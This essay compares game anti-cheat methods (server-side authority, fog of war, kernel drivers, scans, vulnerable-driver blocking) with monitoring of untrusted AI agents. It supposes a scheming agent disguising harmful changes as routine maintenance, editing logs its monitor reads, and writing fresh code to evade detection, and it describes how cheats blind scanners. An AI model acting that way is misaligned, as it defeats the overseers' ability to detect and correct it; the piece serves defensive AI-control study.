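# Lessons from game anti-cheat for monitoring untrusted AI agents

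## Cheating in online games and the question it raises for AI agents

Cheating in online games means using forbidden software or hardware to gain an advantage over other players. Anti-cheat is the software and procedures that game companies use to prevent, detect and punish cheating. It differs from most computer security because the suspect owns the computer on which much of the game runs, and often pays a supplier for tools that avoid detection. Companies have been doing this work since about 2000, and much of what they learned is public.

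Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a related problem. They let AI models carry out tasks with little supervision and want to notice if a model is working against the people overseeing it.

### What happens when a player fires a shot

An online game runs partly on each player's computer, in a program called the client, and partly on the company's server, which runs the match and connects the players. Lee's *The State of Hit Registration* traces a single shot through the client and server in Valorant, a ten-player shooter made by Riot Games. Both simulate the whole match, including the positions of players and projectiles. The server's version is the official one, and the client's is a prediction that lets the player see movement without waiting for the network.

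1. The player presses the fire button. The client sends the server a message that this player fired, with a timestamp for the moment then showing on the player's screen.
2. The client draws the muzzle flash and the bullet's trail straight away. It does not yet show a hit.
3. The message reaches the server a little later, when everyone has moved. The server rewinds its own simulation to the timestamp, including the players' positions and postures, and works out whether the bullet hit and where.
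4. The server sends back the result, and the client plays the effect for a head or body shot. If a message takes 40 milliseconds each way, the effect appears about 80 milliseconds after the trail.

Lee says leaving the result to the server gives all players consistent outcomes and means a cheater gains nothing by altering the client to report false hits. deWet and Straily, two of Valorant's technical leads, say more broadly that the server must never trust a client's view of the world. For movement, the client sends the player's inputs and the position it calculated from them. The server runs its own simulation 128 times a second and corrects the client if the results differ. The engineers also limit how far back the server will rewind. Without a limit, a player on a connection with half a second of delay could kill someone who had reached cover half a second earlier.

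This arrangement still leaves aiming and some hidden information on the player's computer. The server can calculate where a bullet went, but the client supplies the direction of the shot, and a program can produce a message identical to one from a human player. The client also needs an opponent's position slightly before the player is entitled to see it, so that it can draw the opponent coming round a corner without a delay.

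### Cheats, their makers and their buyers

The two main cheats in shooters exploit these gaps. An aimbot aims or fires for the player. A wallhack shows information the player should not have, such as the outlines of opponents behind walls. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) surveyed websites that sell cheats and found that almost every product included both kinds.

Aimbots used to jump to a target instantly, which anyone watching could see. Collins and colleagues report that versions imitating natural aim have largely replaced them, to avoid detection by other players and by software. Triggerbots automate even less, leaving the aiming to the player and firing only when an opponent crosses the sights. Making a cheat look like ordinary play presumably reduces the advantage it provides, but it also makes the cheat much harder to detect from play alone.

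Selling cheats is an organised trade. On the 80 sites in the survey, mostly in Europe and North America, customers subscribe for between a day and three months, at about $10 to $240 a month. The sites carry customer reviews, and most have a status page showing whether each cheat works and whether anti-cheat software detects it. Sellers can operate openly because cheating in a game is not a crime in most countries, though South Korea and China have laws against cheat software. Some cheat developers later work on anti-cheat. VanKuipers, an engineer on Riot's anti-cheat team, spent more than a decade developing cheats for various games before taking the job.

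The buyers are ordinary players, at least tens of thousands a month by the survey's estimate. They need little skill because they buy a finished program to download. Collins and colleagues mention competitive drive and hopes of a professional gaming career among the reasons people cheat.

Game companies care about cheating mainly because it drives other players away. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) lists the resulting loss of revenue among the main harms. Competitive games sell a fair contest, which very small advantages can spoil. deWet and Straily report that when Riot tested pairs of highly skilled, evenly matched players, a 10-millisecond change in the time available to react could move one side's win rate in a fight from 90% to 10%. Human reactions often take around 300 milliseconds, so a program that aims automatically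 gives a far larger advantage than 10 milliseconds.

### The man at the end

Computer security usually assumes that the attacker is an outsider and that the person at the keyboard is on the defender's side. In a man-in-the-middle attack, for example, someone intercepts the traffic between a customer and a bank. Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues (2011), in *Software Protection*, contrast this with the man-at-the-end attack, in which the adversary operates the computer and can examine, probe and change its software and hardware at will. They therefore expect no program, however well protected, to stay intact for long in the attacker's hands.

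Collberg, Davidson and colleagues (2011), in *Toward Digital Asset Protection*, give three reasons why defences of this kind are hard to evaluate: the attacker is an ingenious, motivated human, has unlimited access to the target, and will eventually get through any defence. They conclude that a test of a defence should report how long it lasts against such an attacker. Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023), in *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach*, write that practical protections delay attacks and deter attackers by raising the expected cost of an attack and lowering its expected return. They also point out that the defender cannot rely on other services running on the attacker's device, which leaves only what the defender builds into the protected program and what runs on a remote server.

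Someone who buys a cheat is usually a weaker adversary than this. Collins and colleagues assume the customer has an unaltered copy of Windows, because sellers cannot easily distribute a modified operating system. Microsoft may allow the anti-cheat software to run at a higher privilege level than the cheat. The survey still found cheats on sale for all 11 games it covered, although this advantage should in theory be enough to stop them. The assumption that Windows is unaltered may also now be too favorable to the defender. Koskinas, writing as the head of Riot's anti-cheat work, reports in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* that cheaters willingly turn off Windows' security features or go back to older versions that lack them.

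The model also covers people inside an organisation. Collberg and colleagues give the example of a system administrator who is allowed to edit the backup script and uses that permission to hide destructive code in it. The administrator has real authority, is only partly trusted, and may be able to alter the logs that would show what happened.

### The escalation since 2000

A test version of Even Balance's PunkBuster appeared in September 2000 for the shooter Half-Life. It searched the memory of the player's computer for traces of known cheats. Valve, the maker of Half-Life, released Valve Anti-Cheat with Counter-Strike in 2002. It ran in user mode, the ordinary privilege level of programs. Anti-cheat software later moved into kernel mode, the higher level at which the core of the operating system runs, by using a driver (a program usually written to operate a device). Accounts differ on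 when this happened. Collins and colleagues place it in the mid-2000s. But *Next Level Cheating and Leveling Up Mitigations*, a set of conference slides by Guigo and St. John from 2014, still lists Valve Anti-Cheat and two other leading systems as user-mode software and treats the kernel as the future. A few early systems probably moved to the kernel long before most others did. When Riot Games' */dev/null* announced a driver for the company's coming games, it named three outside anti-cheat systems that already had one. Riot wanted a driver because many cheats were by then running at a higher privilege level than its own software and could falsify the information that software received.

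Riot's driver is part of a system called Vanguard. Tom's Hardware reports that from 2020 it loaded whenever the computer started, whether or not anyone was about to play. *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (Dorner and Klausner, 2024) notes that the protected game would not launch otherwise. Some cheating then moved to places where a driver has trouble detecting it. Koskinas names three favourite methods of the past five years: cheats in the kernel, add-on devices that read the computer's memory directly, and programs that analyse the screen image and supply the player's input. Meanwhile, companies were learning to detect cheating from recorded play on their own servers. Valve announced a machine-learning system for Counter-Strike: Global Offensive in 2017 and presented it publicly as VACNet in 2018. Most recently, in June 2026, Riot made loading at startup optional on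 computers with certain security features switched on (Noorali, 2026, *Riot Games' Vanguard no longer starts on boot for supported PCs*). On those computers, Windows keeps its own tamper-evident record of the drivers that have loaded, so Vanguard can check afterwards which ones loaded while it was not running. About 35% of Riot's players qualified at once.

### The question for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. A company might let an agent edit code and run tests to maintain its software. A monitor is a person, program or model that checks the agent's actions for violations. It could be an engineer who reads each change, a program that blocks certain commands, or a second AI model that reads a log of everything the agent did.

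Much of what a monitor finds will be honest mistakes, as opposed to scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. A scheming agent would have a reason to make a harmful change look like routine maintenance, just as a cheater has a reason to choose an aimbot that imitates human movement. AI control refers to safeguards meant to work even if the AI is trying to defeat them. Developers who take this approach ask whether the safeguards would still work if a model were scheming, without first having to establish whether it is.

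Anti-cheat engineers have long worked under much the same assumption. They cannot tell in advance which players will cheat, so they design for the ones who will. The administrator with the backup script is perhaps a closer match for an AI agent than the player is, because the agent also has real permissions it could misuse and the developer normally owns the computers involved. But games have a long public history of large numbers of people trying to evade detection and of defenders adjusting in response, which cases of insider sabotage mostly lack.

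The question has two parts: which monitoring strategies worked against people who were trying to evade them, and which of the reasons they worked apply to an AI agent. The second part is harder, because a defence may have worked in games because cheaters dislike spending money or losing an account they have played on for years, and it is not obvious what would replace those motives in an AI model. No published work seems to compare the two fields at length, so most conclusions about AI drawn from games are inferences.

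### What it means for a defence to hold up

No anti-cheat system has put an end to cheating, so "held up" has to mean something less than that. Four measures are useful.

The first is fewer affected matches. Before Vanguard came to League of Legends, its team strategy game, Riot Games reported that as many as 1 in 15 games worldwide had contained a player using a script or a bot, and as many as 1 in 5 in some regions. Koskinas's figure for 2026 is about 0.7% of ranked matches on PC, across League of Legends and Valorant together. The later figure is much lower, but the two cover different sets of games, and the earlier one is a peak. A company can also count only the cheaters it notices, so a low figure may reflect little cheating or poor detection.

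The cost to the cheater is easier to observe from outside, because cheat sellers publish their prices. Collins and colleagues found that these prices follow the technical strength of a game's anti-cheat software more closely than any other factor they examined, including the game's popularity. The cost also includes equipment, such as the $6,000 memory-reading devices Koskinas mentions.

A third measure is how long each cheat works before the company can detect it, which is the test Collberg and colleagues asked for. This differs from the life of a cheater's account, which companies report more often, because a cheat can outlast many of the accounts that use it. Riot Games reported that after Vanguard arrived in League of Legends, the number of games a cheater could play before a ban fell from more than 45 to fewer than 10. It said most of the remaining delay was deliberate, to slow cheat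 developers in working out how they were detected.

Finally, a defence should produce few wrongful bans. A company could improve its results on the other three measures by banning people on weak evidence. Honest players far outnumber cheaters, so even a small error rate would lead to many wrongful bans.

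## Keeping decisions and information on the server

A game company can try to detect cheats in use, or it can design the game in a way that leaves cheats nothing to exploit. Chamberlain writes in *VALORANT Anti-Cheat* that Riot prefers to prevent as many cheats as possible, then detect those it cannot prevent.

Detection requires a judgement about each player, which can be wrong, and cheat developers can experiment to find out what triggers detection. When the company removes an ability instead, it does not need to know who the cheaters are, it bans nobody by mistake, and even a cheater who fully understands the defence gains little from that knowledge. However, the company can only remove abilities that honest players do not need. For an AI agent, the equivalent of removing an ability would be keeping a password out of its reach instead of watching how it uses the password.

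### Letting the server decide what happened

Valorant's server independently determines whether a shot hit, and the same approach can cover almost everything else in a match. NCC Group, a security company, describes the goal as trusting the client as little as possible, which usually makes the game less responsive.

Almost two decades ago, according to Koskinas, cheaters could often change a value in the client's memory and the client would send the new value to the server, where it affected everyone in the match. Competitive games now generally run on servers that simulate the whole match and reject impossible requests. Koskinas says these servers have made invulnerability, infinite ammunition and teleporting rare. No figures support that claim, but it makes sense because the server keeps the ammunition count that matters, so a cheater who edits the number on the client changes only the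 display.

Alangari and Alharbi describe a small before-and-after test using a number-guessing game. The client originally calculated and reported the result of each battle, so a cheater could win by altering or replaying a single message. Once the server recalculated the result, the same tampering had no effect. In the ratings they reproduce, this approach scores 4 out of 4 for resistance to tampering, compared with 3 for a kernel driver and 1 for searching for known cheat programs. It scores only 2 for low overhead, because the server has to simulate or check every action.

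Keeping decisions on the server can also make the game worse for honest players with poor connections. If a player's input arrives late, Valorant's server continues as if the player were still holding the same keys, and the result becomes official. deWet and Straily explain that the player with the bad connection may see characters jump to corrected positions, while the other nine players see smooth movement.

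None of this affects a wallhack, which sends the server nothing false. It only reads information that the client already has.

### Map hacks in strategy games

*OpenConflict* (Bursztein, Hamburg and colleagues, 2011) studied this problem in real-time strategy games, where players command armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. The hidden area is called the fog of war. Most of these games ran directly between the players' computers, without a central server. Each client sent its entire state to the others and relied on them to hide what their players were not supposed to see.

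The researchers built a tool that read hidden information from memory, and it quickly revealed the hidden parts of the map in all the strategy games they tested. A remote observer can't detect this cheat because reading the map changes neither the game nor the network traffic. An opponent can detect a cheat that gives a player stronger units, because it makes the clients' records disagree.

One defence is to have each computer hold only what its player can see. This is awkward without a server. If Alice is playing Bob, his computer should send her the units she can see, but Bob must not be able to tell which ones those are, because that would show where her own units are. If Alice's computer requests only certain parts of the map, the request also reveals her position.

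OpenConflict uses private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding what two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Alice's list contains the map cells she can see, and Bob's contains the cells his units occupy.

1. Bob's computer chooses a secret number k. A public function H turns each cell v into a mathematical object that the computers can raise to a power. For each cell containing one of his units, Bob's computer calculates H(v)^k and uses the result as a key to encrypt the details of that unit. It sends all the encrypted entries to Alice in random order.
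2. For each cell that Alice can see, her computer chooses a random number r and sends H(v)^r. The random number disguises the cell.
3. Bob's computer raises this to the power k and returns H(v)^(rk).
4. Alice's computer removes r, leaving H(v)^k. This decrypts Bob's entry for that cell, if there is one. She cannot read the entries for any other cell.

The computers then swap roles so that Bob can see Alice's units where he is entitled to. To test whether this was fast enough, Bursztein and colleagues analysed 1,000 StarCraft II matches between top players. A player typically had no more than 150 units and saw no more than 4,500 cells, about a third of the map. Grouping neighbouring cells into larger squares cut the number of queries about sixfold. With standard cryptographic settings, the calculations would still have taken about 750 milliseconds, far too long for a fast game. The team reduced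 this to 22 milliseconds on one processor core at the peak of a typical match, partly by using weaker encryption. The encryption only had to last about an hour, since the positions no longer matter after the match.

The protocol assumes that Alice's computer asks only about cells she can see, but a modified client could ask about others. The researchers suggested having players sign a record of their actions during the match and a central server check it afterwards, but left this for future work. They considered the problem straightforward for slower games with a central server, because the server can send each client exactly what its player is allowed to know.

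### Fog of war in Valorant

The League of Legends server withholds an opponent's position until the client needs to display it. Chamberlain set out to do the same for Valorant, which was much harder because the map is three-dimensional and an opponent who comes into view can kill the player almost at once.

In the prototype, the server checked visibility before sending each update. It drew a straight line from the player's viewpoint to the centre of every other character or object. If a wall blocked the line, the server stopped sending updates about that object and instructed the client to hide it and eventually delete it. When the line was clear again, the server sent whatever the client had missed.

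This worked against wallhacks, but for honest players, opponents could appear suddenly or stay invisible, because a corner could hide the centre of an opponent's body while leaving a shoulder in plain view. Chamberlain tried ten lines per object, which took ten times as much computation and still missed some cases. A look-ahead worked better. The server enlarged an imaginary box around each opponent by the opponent's velocity times somewhat more than the expected network delay, so it sent the opponent's position just before the opponent came round the corner.

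The final version keeps the look-ahead but replaces the lines with a table. Riot divides each map into cells and calculates in advance which cells are visible from which others. During the match, the server only looks up the player's cell and the opponent's. The table treats two cells as visible to each other if any part of one is visible from any part of the other. Its errors therefore tend to reveal a hidden opponent slightly early, which helps cheaters a little but does not disturb anyone else.

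### How much a wallhack still gains: a worked example

Suppose a message takes 35 milliseconds to travel to the server and back, and players run at 5 metres a second. These are example figures, not Riot's settings.

The client shows a player's own steps immediately. When the player steps round a corner, the server has to receive that movement, process it and send back the position of anyone standing there, and the client then has to draw them. On the assumptions deWet and Straily use for network delay, this takes about 100 milliseconds:

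- 35 milliseconds for the round trip;
- about 16 milliseconds on a server that updates 128 times a second;
- 50 milliseconds on a client that draws 60 frames a second.

The server has to send opponents' positions at least 100 milliseconds before the player might need them, or the opponents will appear late. An opponent running at 5 metres a second covers half a metre in that time, so the server starts sending the opponent's position half a metre before the opponent comes into view.

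With fog of war, a cheater who stands still and watches the corner sees this opponent 100 milliseconds earlier than an honest player would. Without it, the cheater could have followed the opponent across the whole map. If the opponent had waited well behind the wall for 20 seconds, fog of war should have hidden them from the wallhack the entire time.

So the cheater loses nearly all the information useful for planning but keeps a small head start in a fight. That head start is too short for a person to react fully, but it is ten times the difference that reversed the odds in Riot's tests.

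The table of cells can add more look-ahead than the network does. If cells were 2 metres wide, the server might start sending a position up to 2 metres too early, which is another 400 milliseconds at running speed. Slow connections also need a longer look-ahead. A round trip of 150 milliseconds raises the total to about 216 milliseconds, or 1.1 metres at running speed.

Chamberlain expected to tighten these margins as Riot gathered data on players' delays, but they cannot shrink to zero. In Riot Games' *On Peeker's Advantage & Ranked*, Straily writes that network delay will always give an advantage to a player coming round a corner.

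### What the defence costs

Server load was the first serious obstacle to fog of war in Valorant. A ten-player match needed more than 350 visibility checks per update, and the early version doubled the time each update took, which would have cut the server's update rate from 128 a second to 64. The table reduced the share of server time spent on fog of war from 50% to less than 2%. Chamberlain says the system now improves performance overall, because the server sends fewer messages.

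Matches with more players are harder, since the number of pairs to check grows roughly with the square of the number of players. Facepunch's survival game Rust can have hundreds of players on one server. *Jungle Update* (2025) switched on a similar system by default, but let it be disabled on older hardware or unsuitable custom maps. A few months later, *Maintenance* (2025) reported that the checks sometimes took up to 8 milliseconds, with 10,000 queries for 350 players. By comparison, Valorant's server has slightly less than 8 milliseconds for an entire update. Facepunch reduced the work by checking each pair of players once instead of twice, reusing results within an update and running checks in parallel. It made the new code the default in spring 2026.

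Fog of war also broke parts of Valorant unrelated to cheating. If a hidden opponent began defusing the bomb, the server did not send that event to the player's client. A player who then came round the corner saw the opponent standing normally, and shots aimed at that figure could miss. Riot's engineers built a common system for restarting animations and effects at the right point when a character comes into view. Chamberlain says this was possible only because work on fog of war began so early in the game's development.

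The defence can also fail without anyone noticing, because players do not see the extra information their computers receive. Chamberlain wrote wallhacks to test the defence and set up automated matches in which bots move in and out of view. Riot also records how often the server treats each character as visible. Those records exposed a bug in which one character's jump left an inaudible sound playing in a loop, so the server kept sending that character's position to opponents. A company that takes an ability away from players therefore still needs monitoring, but of its own system rather than of the players.

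Sending everything through a server also takes time. Under its starting assumptions, Riot calculated that a player coming round a corner would have about 141 milliseconds longer to react than an opponent waiting there. Faster servers and a private network cut this to about 100 milliseconds, or 71 if the waiting player's computer draws 144 frames a second. *The Effects of Network Latency on the Peeker's Advantage* found in two user studies that the waiting player's delay matters more than the other player's.

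*BlackMirror* (Park, Ahmad and Lee, 2020) argues that these problems make the server the wrong place to filter information. According to the paper, a strict filter makes opponents appear suddenly, so in practice companies let too much information through. Its system instead keeps opponents' positions in an enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects even from the computer's owner. Code inside the enclave checks visibility for each frame and releases only the opponents the player should see. In the shooter Quake II, this added an average of 0.57 milliseconds per frame, and the visibility check was at least 97% accurate.

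Riot's experience suggests that Park and colleagues were right about the imprecision but too pessimistic about the load. Their own design has a different weakness because it relies on the processor's protection holding up on a computer the cheater controls. They excluded side-channel attacks, which infer protected data indirectly, although researchers had already demonstrated many against this type of enclave.

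### What the server cannot take away

How much a company can withhold depends on the game. Koskinas says hardware for reading a computer's memory gives a cheater little advantage in League of Legends, because the client holds little hidden information. Such hardware is much more useful in Valorant, where the fog of war cannot keep all hidden information from the client.

Scripts and bots were common in League of Legends before Vanguard, even though the server already hid opponents' positions. A script can cast a spell with better timing than a person could, using only information legitimately shown on the screen.

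The same applies to programs that use the screen image to aim in Valorant. The server can reject a shot from an empty weapon or one that passes through a solid wall, but not an accurate shot at a visible opponent. To catch such a program, the company has to find it on the player's computer or recognise it from a pattern across many shots.

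## Software that inspects the player's computer

Most competitive games come with software that searches the player's computer for cheats. Game companies say little about how it works because cheat developers would read the explanation too. Much of the public information comes from security researchers and cheat developers who reverse-engineered the software, and Dorner and Klausner compiled findings on four products. BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat protect games made by many companies, FACEIT Anti-Cheat protects matches on FACEIT's competitive platform, and Vanguard protects Riot's games. All four now include a kernel driver, but most of their scanning methods would also work in user mode, because an ordinary Windows program can read the memory of other ordinary programs.

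### What a scan can find

A signature is a sequence of bytes that appears in a known cheat and, ideally, in no other program. The company obtains a copy of the cheat, picks out a distinctive sequence and has its software search for it on every player's computer. BattlEye searches for its signatures in the game's memory and in other memory that contains executable code. A few signatures come with the program, but BattlEye's server sends most of them during play. A match is strong evidence of cheating and identifies the cheat.

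Signatures fail against cheats the company has never obtained. A cheat developer who sells to a small, closed group may keep the company from getting a copy for a long time, and any change to a known cheat may remove the sequence that the signature matches. The method is also intrusive, because it searches programs that have nothing to do with the game. In the ratings that Alangari and Alharbi reproduce, searching for known cheats gets 1 out of 4 for non-invasiveness, which is worse than a kernel driver's 2.

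Integrity checks look for changes to the game instead. In the simplest kind, the company calculates a hash of each game file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. Easy Anti-Cheat downloads a signed catalogue of the correct hashes and checks each file against it when the game opens that file. If a file does not match, the player can only play offline. File checks are cheap and easy to add, but they score only 1 out of 4 for resistance to tampering, and many cheats never change the game's files.

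Another integrity check examines code in memory, which normally comes from a program file that Windows has a record of loading. BattlEye searches for executable code with no such origin, which suggests that a cheat has inserted it. Easy Anti-Cheat does the same and sends the company any text and system calls it finds in the suspicious code. This check can catch a cheat that nobody has seen before, but it misses one that runs as a separate program and only reads the game's memory, because the game stays unchanged.

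Process scans look for those separate programs. BattlEye lists everything running on the computer and compares names and file locations with a blocklist. Easy Anti-Cheat checks the titles of open windows and which programs have permission from Windows to read or write the game's memory. A cheat developer can choose any name or title, so these are weak evidence. Access to the game's memory is better evidence because many cheats cannot work without it.

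BattlEye also looks for network connections to known cheat sellers. To prevent piracy, sellers usually make a cheat log in to their server to confirm that the customer has paid, and the cheat often keeps the connection open. When BattlEye finds something suspicious, its server can send more scanning modules to that computer to collect further information, rather than ban the player.

Obfuscation makes the game and the anti-cheat software harder for cheat developers to understand, though it doesn't detect cheating itself. A program can keep its code encrypted and decrypt each part only when it is about to run. It can also move a value, such as a player's health, to a new place in memory whenever the value changes. All four products disguise their own code too, in some cases by translating it into instructions for an invented processor. Analysts can still recover parts of the code from memory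 while the program runs, so obfuscation only delays cheat developers, and the company has to keep changing the disguise. Obfuscation also makes the software run slower.

### Why user-mode software cannot trust the answers

A user-mode scanner requests information from the Windows kernel, such as which programs are running or what a part of memory contains. A cheat running in the kernel can intercept the request and return a result that leaves the cheat out. The scanner then compares false information with its signatures and finds nothing. Koskinas writes that a cheat driver can completely blind user-mode anti-cheat software in this way.

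The problem comes from how processors separate privilege levels. Code in the kernel can read and change all memory, including that of user-mode programs, and it controls how those programs run. A user-mode program cannot read the kernel's memory. Better signatures therefore do not help a user-mode scanner, because it never receives the data that would contain them.

Anti-cheat software can sometimes catch a careless falsification by running a check whose correct result is roughly known in advance. BattlEye counts the visible windows on the desktop and treats a count below two as falsified. It also pauses for one second and measures how much time passed in the game. More than 1.2 seconds suggests that a cheat is speeding up the game, or that the game is running on a simulated computer. These checks work only until the cheat developer learns to return a plausible result.

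A clean scan is weak evidence that a player isn't cheating if the player can control what the scanner receives. A clean log is presumably also weak evidence about what an AI agent did if the agent can edit the log that its monitor reads.

### How Windows protects the kernel

Cheats in the kernel can defeat user-mode scanning, so anti-cheat depends heavily on how hard it is to get code into the kernel. Windows requires drivers to have a digital signature, which shows who vouched for the driver and that nobody has altered it since signing.

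Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver security*, describes two signing programmes. Under the current one, Microsoft checks the publisher's identity, scans the driver for malware, requires compatibility test results and then signs the driver itself. An older programme, dating from the early 2000s, let outside certificate authorities issue signing certificates to driver publishers, with varying checks on the publisher and none on the driver's security. Publishers had to guard their own signing keys, and some keys were stolen or abused. Microsoft retired the programme in 2021, but Windows continued to trust many drivers signed under it.

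Microsoft began removing that trust with its April 2026 update. Windows first monitors which drivers a computer loads, for at least 100 hours of use and, on Windows 11, three restarts. If all of them meet the new policy, Windows starts blocking old drivers that are not on an exception list of reputable drivers. If any of them would be blocked, Windows leaves the policy off and restarts the evaluation. This caution is understandable, because blocking a driver can stop a device from working.

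A cheat developer can also buy a signing certificate, for about $600 a year according to Koskinas. The seller asks for proof of identity and business documents, which few cheat developers want to provide. Once the anti-cheat team recognises the certificate, the team can easily find every customer whose computer loads a driver signed with it.

Windows also has a defence against code that is already in the kernel. Kernel Patch Protection, which Microsoft introduced in 2005, regularly checks certain critical parts of the kernel for changes and shuts the computer down if it finds any. It cannot be a complete defence, because drivers run at the same privilege level as the check.

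Vulnerable drivers undermine the signing system in a different way. These are validly signed drivers from honest publishers, usually for some device, with a flaw that lets other code reach the kernel. A malware scan is unlikely to flag them because they aren't malware. Koskinas says cheaters can choose from hundreds of them. Normally the manufacturer would fix the flaw and withdraw the old signature, but some manufacturers have gone out of business. Withdrawing the signature would then stop their customers' keyboards or other devices from working, with no replacement driver to install.

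Microsoft maintains a blocklist of known vulnerable drivers. According to Koskinas, Windows enforces it when the owner turns on a set of protections that use the processor's virtualisation features. One of them, memory integrity, runs in an isolated area with more privilege than the kernel and checks kernel code before it can run. It can slow games down. In September, Killian (2026) reported in *Heads Up, Gamers* that Microsoft's October update would turn memory integrity on for millions of computers, and explained how to turn it off. Cheaters have a stronger reason to turn it off than players who only want to avoid the slowdown.

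### Who loads first

A kernel driver gives anti-cheat software the same privilege level as the most capable common cheats, so the software can prevent some cheating as well as look for it. Vanguard's driver restricts other programs' access to the game, so a cheat trying to load its code into the game either fails or is soon detected. Koskinas says such cheats now account for less than about 10% of the matches on Riot's PC games that contain a cheater. One way Vanguard restricts access, according to Dorner and Klausner, is by hiding parts of the game's memory from every thread of execution it has not specifically allowed.

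Drivers can also watch events as they happen. FACEIT's driver has Windows notify it whenever a program starts or loads another file. Easy Anti-Cheat records which drivers load or try to load, and sends this record to the company's servers.

But when both sides have equal privilege, load order can determine which one can deceive the other. Suppose the anti-cheat driver starts only when the player opens the game. A vulnerable driver could load earlier, let a cheat into the kernel and unload before the anti-cheat driver starts. The cheat would then already be in a position to hide. Koskinas calls this the "Who Loads First?" problem.

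This is why Vanguard, from its release in 2020, started when the computer booted. Its driver kept a local list of the vulnerable drivers that cheaters used most, so it could detect and respond to them without connecting to a server. If one appeared, Vanguard shut itself down, and the game would not start until the player restarted the computer. If Vanguard was still running when the player opened the game, it had been monitoring the computer since startup and had detected none of the listed drivers.

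A player could switch Vanguard off at any time but had to restart the computer before playing again, because a cheat could have loaded undetected while Vanguard was off. Dorner and Klausner found that FACEIT's driver, like Vanguard, started with the computer, although Koskinas describes this as unique to Vanguard.

A game-hacking researcher defended the design in secret club's *Why anti-cheat software utilize kernel drivers*, written soon after Vanguard's release. The researcher disclosed having taken part in Riot's bug bounty programme. The article compares the problem to checking whether somebody has opened a parcel in the post. Inspecting the parcel on arrival may not reveal this, especially as the inspector often does not know exactly what it should contain, so the reliable method is to watch it for the whole journey.

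Starting early still leaves two gaps. Vanguard's list contains only the vulnerable drivers Riot knows about, so a newly discovered one can get through, much as a new cheat gets past a signature scan. Some cheats also start before Windows and any of its drivers have loaded. Companies use the computer's hardware to counter these cheats.

Koskinas estimates that policing vulnerable drivers makes up nearly a third of what Vanguard does, and says the task is harder because many honest players use the same drivers without knowing about the flaw.

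### Cheats written by AI

AI coding agents have made it much easier to create a cheat. Koskinas reported in June 2026 that Riot was finding more distinct cheats than ever, many of them used by only one person. Previously, someone without programming skills had to buy a cheat that other customers also used.

Signature scanning works best when a single signature catches hundreds of a cheat's customers, so it works poorly when each customer has a different cheat. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people each use a different AI-written cheat. A company relying on signatures would have to obtain and analyse all 200 cheats, and each signature would catch only one person. If all 200 cheats enter the kernel through the same ten vulnerable drivers, a list of those ten drivers would be enough to catch everyone.

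Riot takes the latter approach, concentrating on the ways cheats get into the kernel. Koskinas says this has let it keep up with the larger number of cheats. An AI model can write a new cheat in minutes, but the cheat still has to get past Windows' restrictions on kernel code. There are far fewer ways of doing that than cheats. Finding a new way is harder than writing another cheat that uses an old one, although AI models have become much better at finding software flaws too.

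Koskinas supports the claim with a chart of monthly bans and the number of distinct cheats Riot finds each day. The chart is limited evidence, because it covers only cheats that Riot detected. More bans could mean better detection or more cheaters. The chart also leaves out simple scripts that find opponents by their colour on the screen and aim automatically. Koskinas says these scripts are what AI models most often write for Valorant, and that there are too many to be worth counting. They do not need to enter the kernel, so watching the routes into it would not reveal them.

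The lesson for AI agents may be similar, though this is an inference. An agent can write new code for every attempt, so a monitor that recognises known harmful code will always be out of date. The agent still needs a password, a network connection or permission to change a file before it can do much damage, and a monitor can watch those instead. This would do little to prevent harm that an agent can cause using only the access its task requires.

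### Comparing anti-cheat software with rootkits

A rootkit is malicious software that hides deep in a computer and gives an attacker continued access to it. Critics often call kernel anti-cheat a rootkit. Dorner and Klausner tried to test this comparison by scoring anti-cheat products on seven typical rootkit properties, which they took from earlier research. Each property was worth one point, and they called a product rootkit-like if it scored four or more. They relied on published analyses by security researchers and cheat developers rather than examining the products themselves, and awarded a point only where the evidence was clear.

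| Property | BattlEye | Easy Anti-Cheat | FACEIT | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evades inspection | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disguises its own code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starts with the computer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allows remote access | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sends out information about the computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulates network traffic | No | No | No | No |
| Is hard to remove | No | No | Yes | No |
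| **Score** | **3** | **2** | **5** | **4** |

FACEIT and Vanguard therefore counted as rootkit-like. For comparison, Dorner and Klausner scored Flame, a rootkit that the security company Kaspersky found in the Middle East in 2012. It got 5 points, the same as FACEIT.

The individual rows are more informative than the totals. Every property counts equally, so FACEIT's lack of clear removal instructions counts as much as remote access to a computer would. All four products get a point for disguising their code, but Flame does not. BattlEye gets a point for remote access largely because it sends a lot of data to its server, and another for sending out information. Vanguard gets no point for remote access, although Riot can disable or uninstall it remotely. Dorner and Klausner warn that attackers who took over this feature could reach the kernel.

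The scores may also partly reflect how much outsiders know about each product. BattlEye is relatively easy to defeat, so there are many accounts of how it works. FACEIT and Riot are more secretive. A product that keeps analysts out could score lower than it should because nobody has published the evidence.

The study shows that effective anti-cheat software uses many of the same techniques as rootkits. Both are designed to start early, see everything on the computer and resist examination. They differ mainly in who operates the software and whether the computer's owner agreed to it, and a count of technical features measures neither.

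### Privacy, crashes and misuse

A writer at OSnews objects that players must give a game company control of their whole computer to play. The writer keeps a separate computer for League of Legends, with nothing valuable on it, but points out that most people cannot do this. A government that wanted access to a very large number of computers could pressure a few anti-cheat companies.

The secret club article replies that spying does not require a kernel driver. Any ordinary program a player installs can already read saved passwords, record keystrokes and look through files, so nearly all spyware runs in user mode. This is a good answer to the claim that a driver exposes private data that was previously safe. It is a less convincing answer to concerns about control of the computer, because a malicious driver could also hide from the player's security software, which is much harder for an ordinary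 program to do.

Anti-cheat software may also need the player's consent. European Union privacy rules include an exception that allows software to read data from a user's device without consent if this is strictly necessary for the service. In a legal analysis summarised by Alangari and Alharbi, Greidanus argues that scanning beyond the game's own process generally falls outside this exception, so the company needs the player's informed consent. Most privacy policies Greidanus examined mentioned anti-cheat only vaguely and did not disclose that the software loads into the kernel, scans other programs or may take screenshots.

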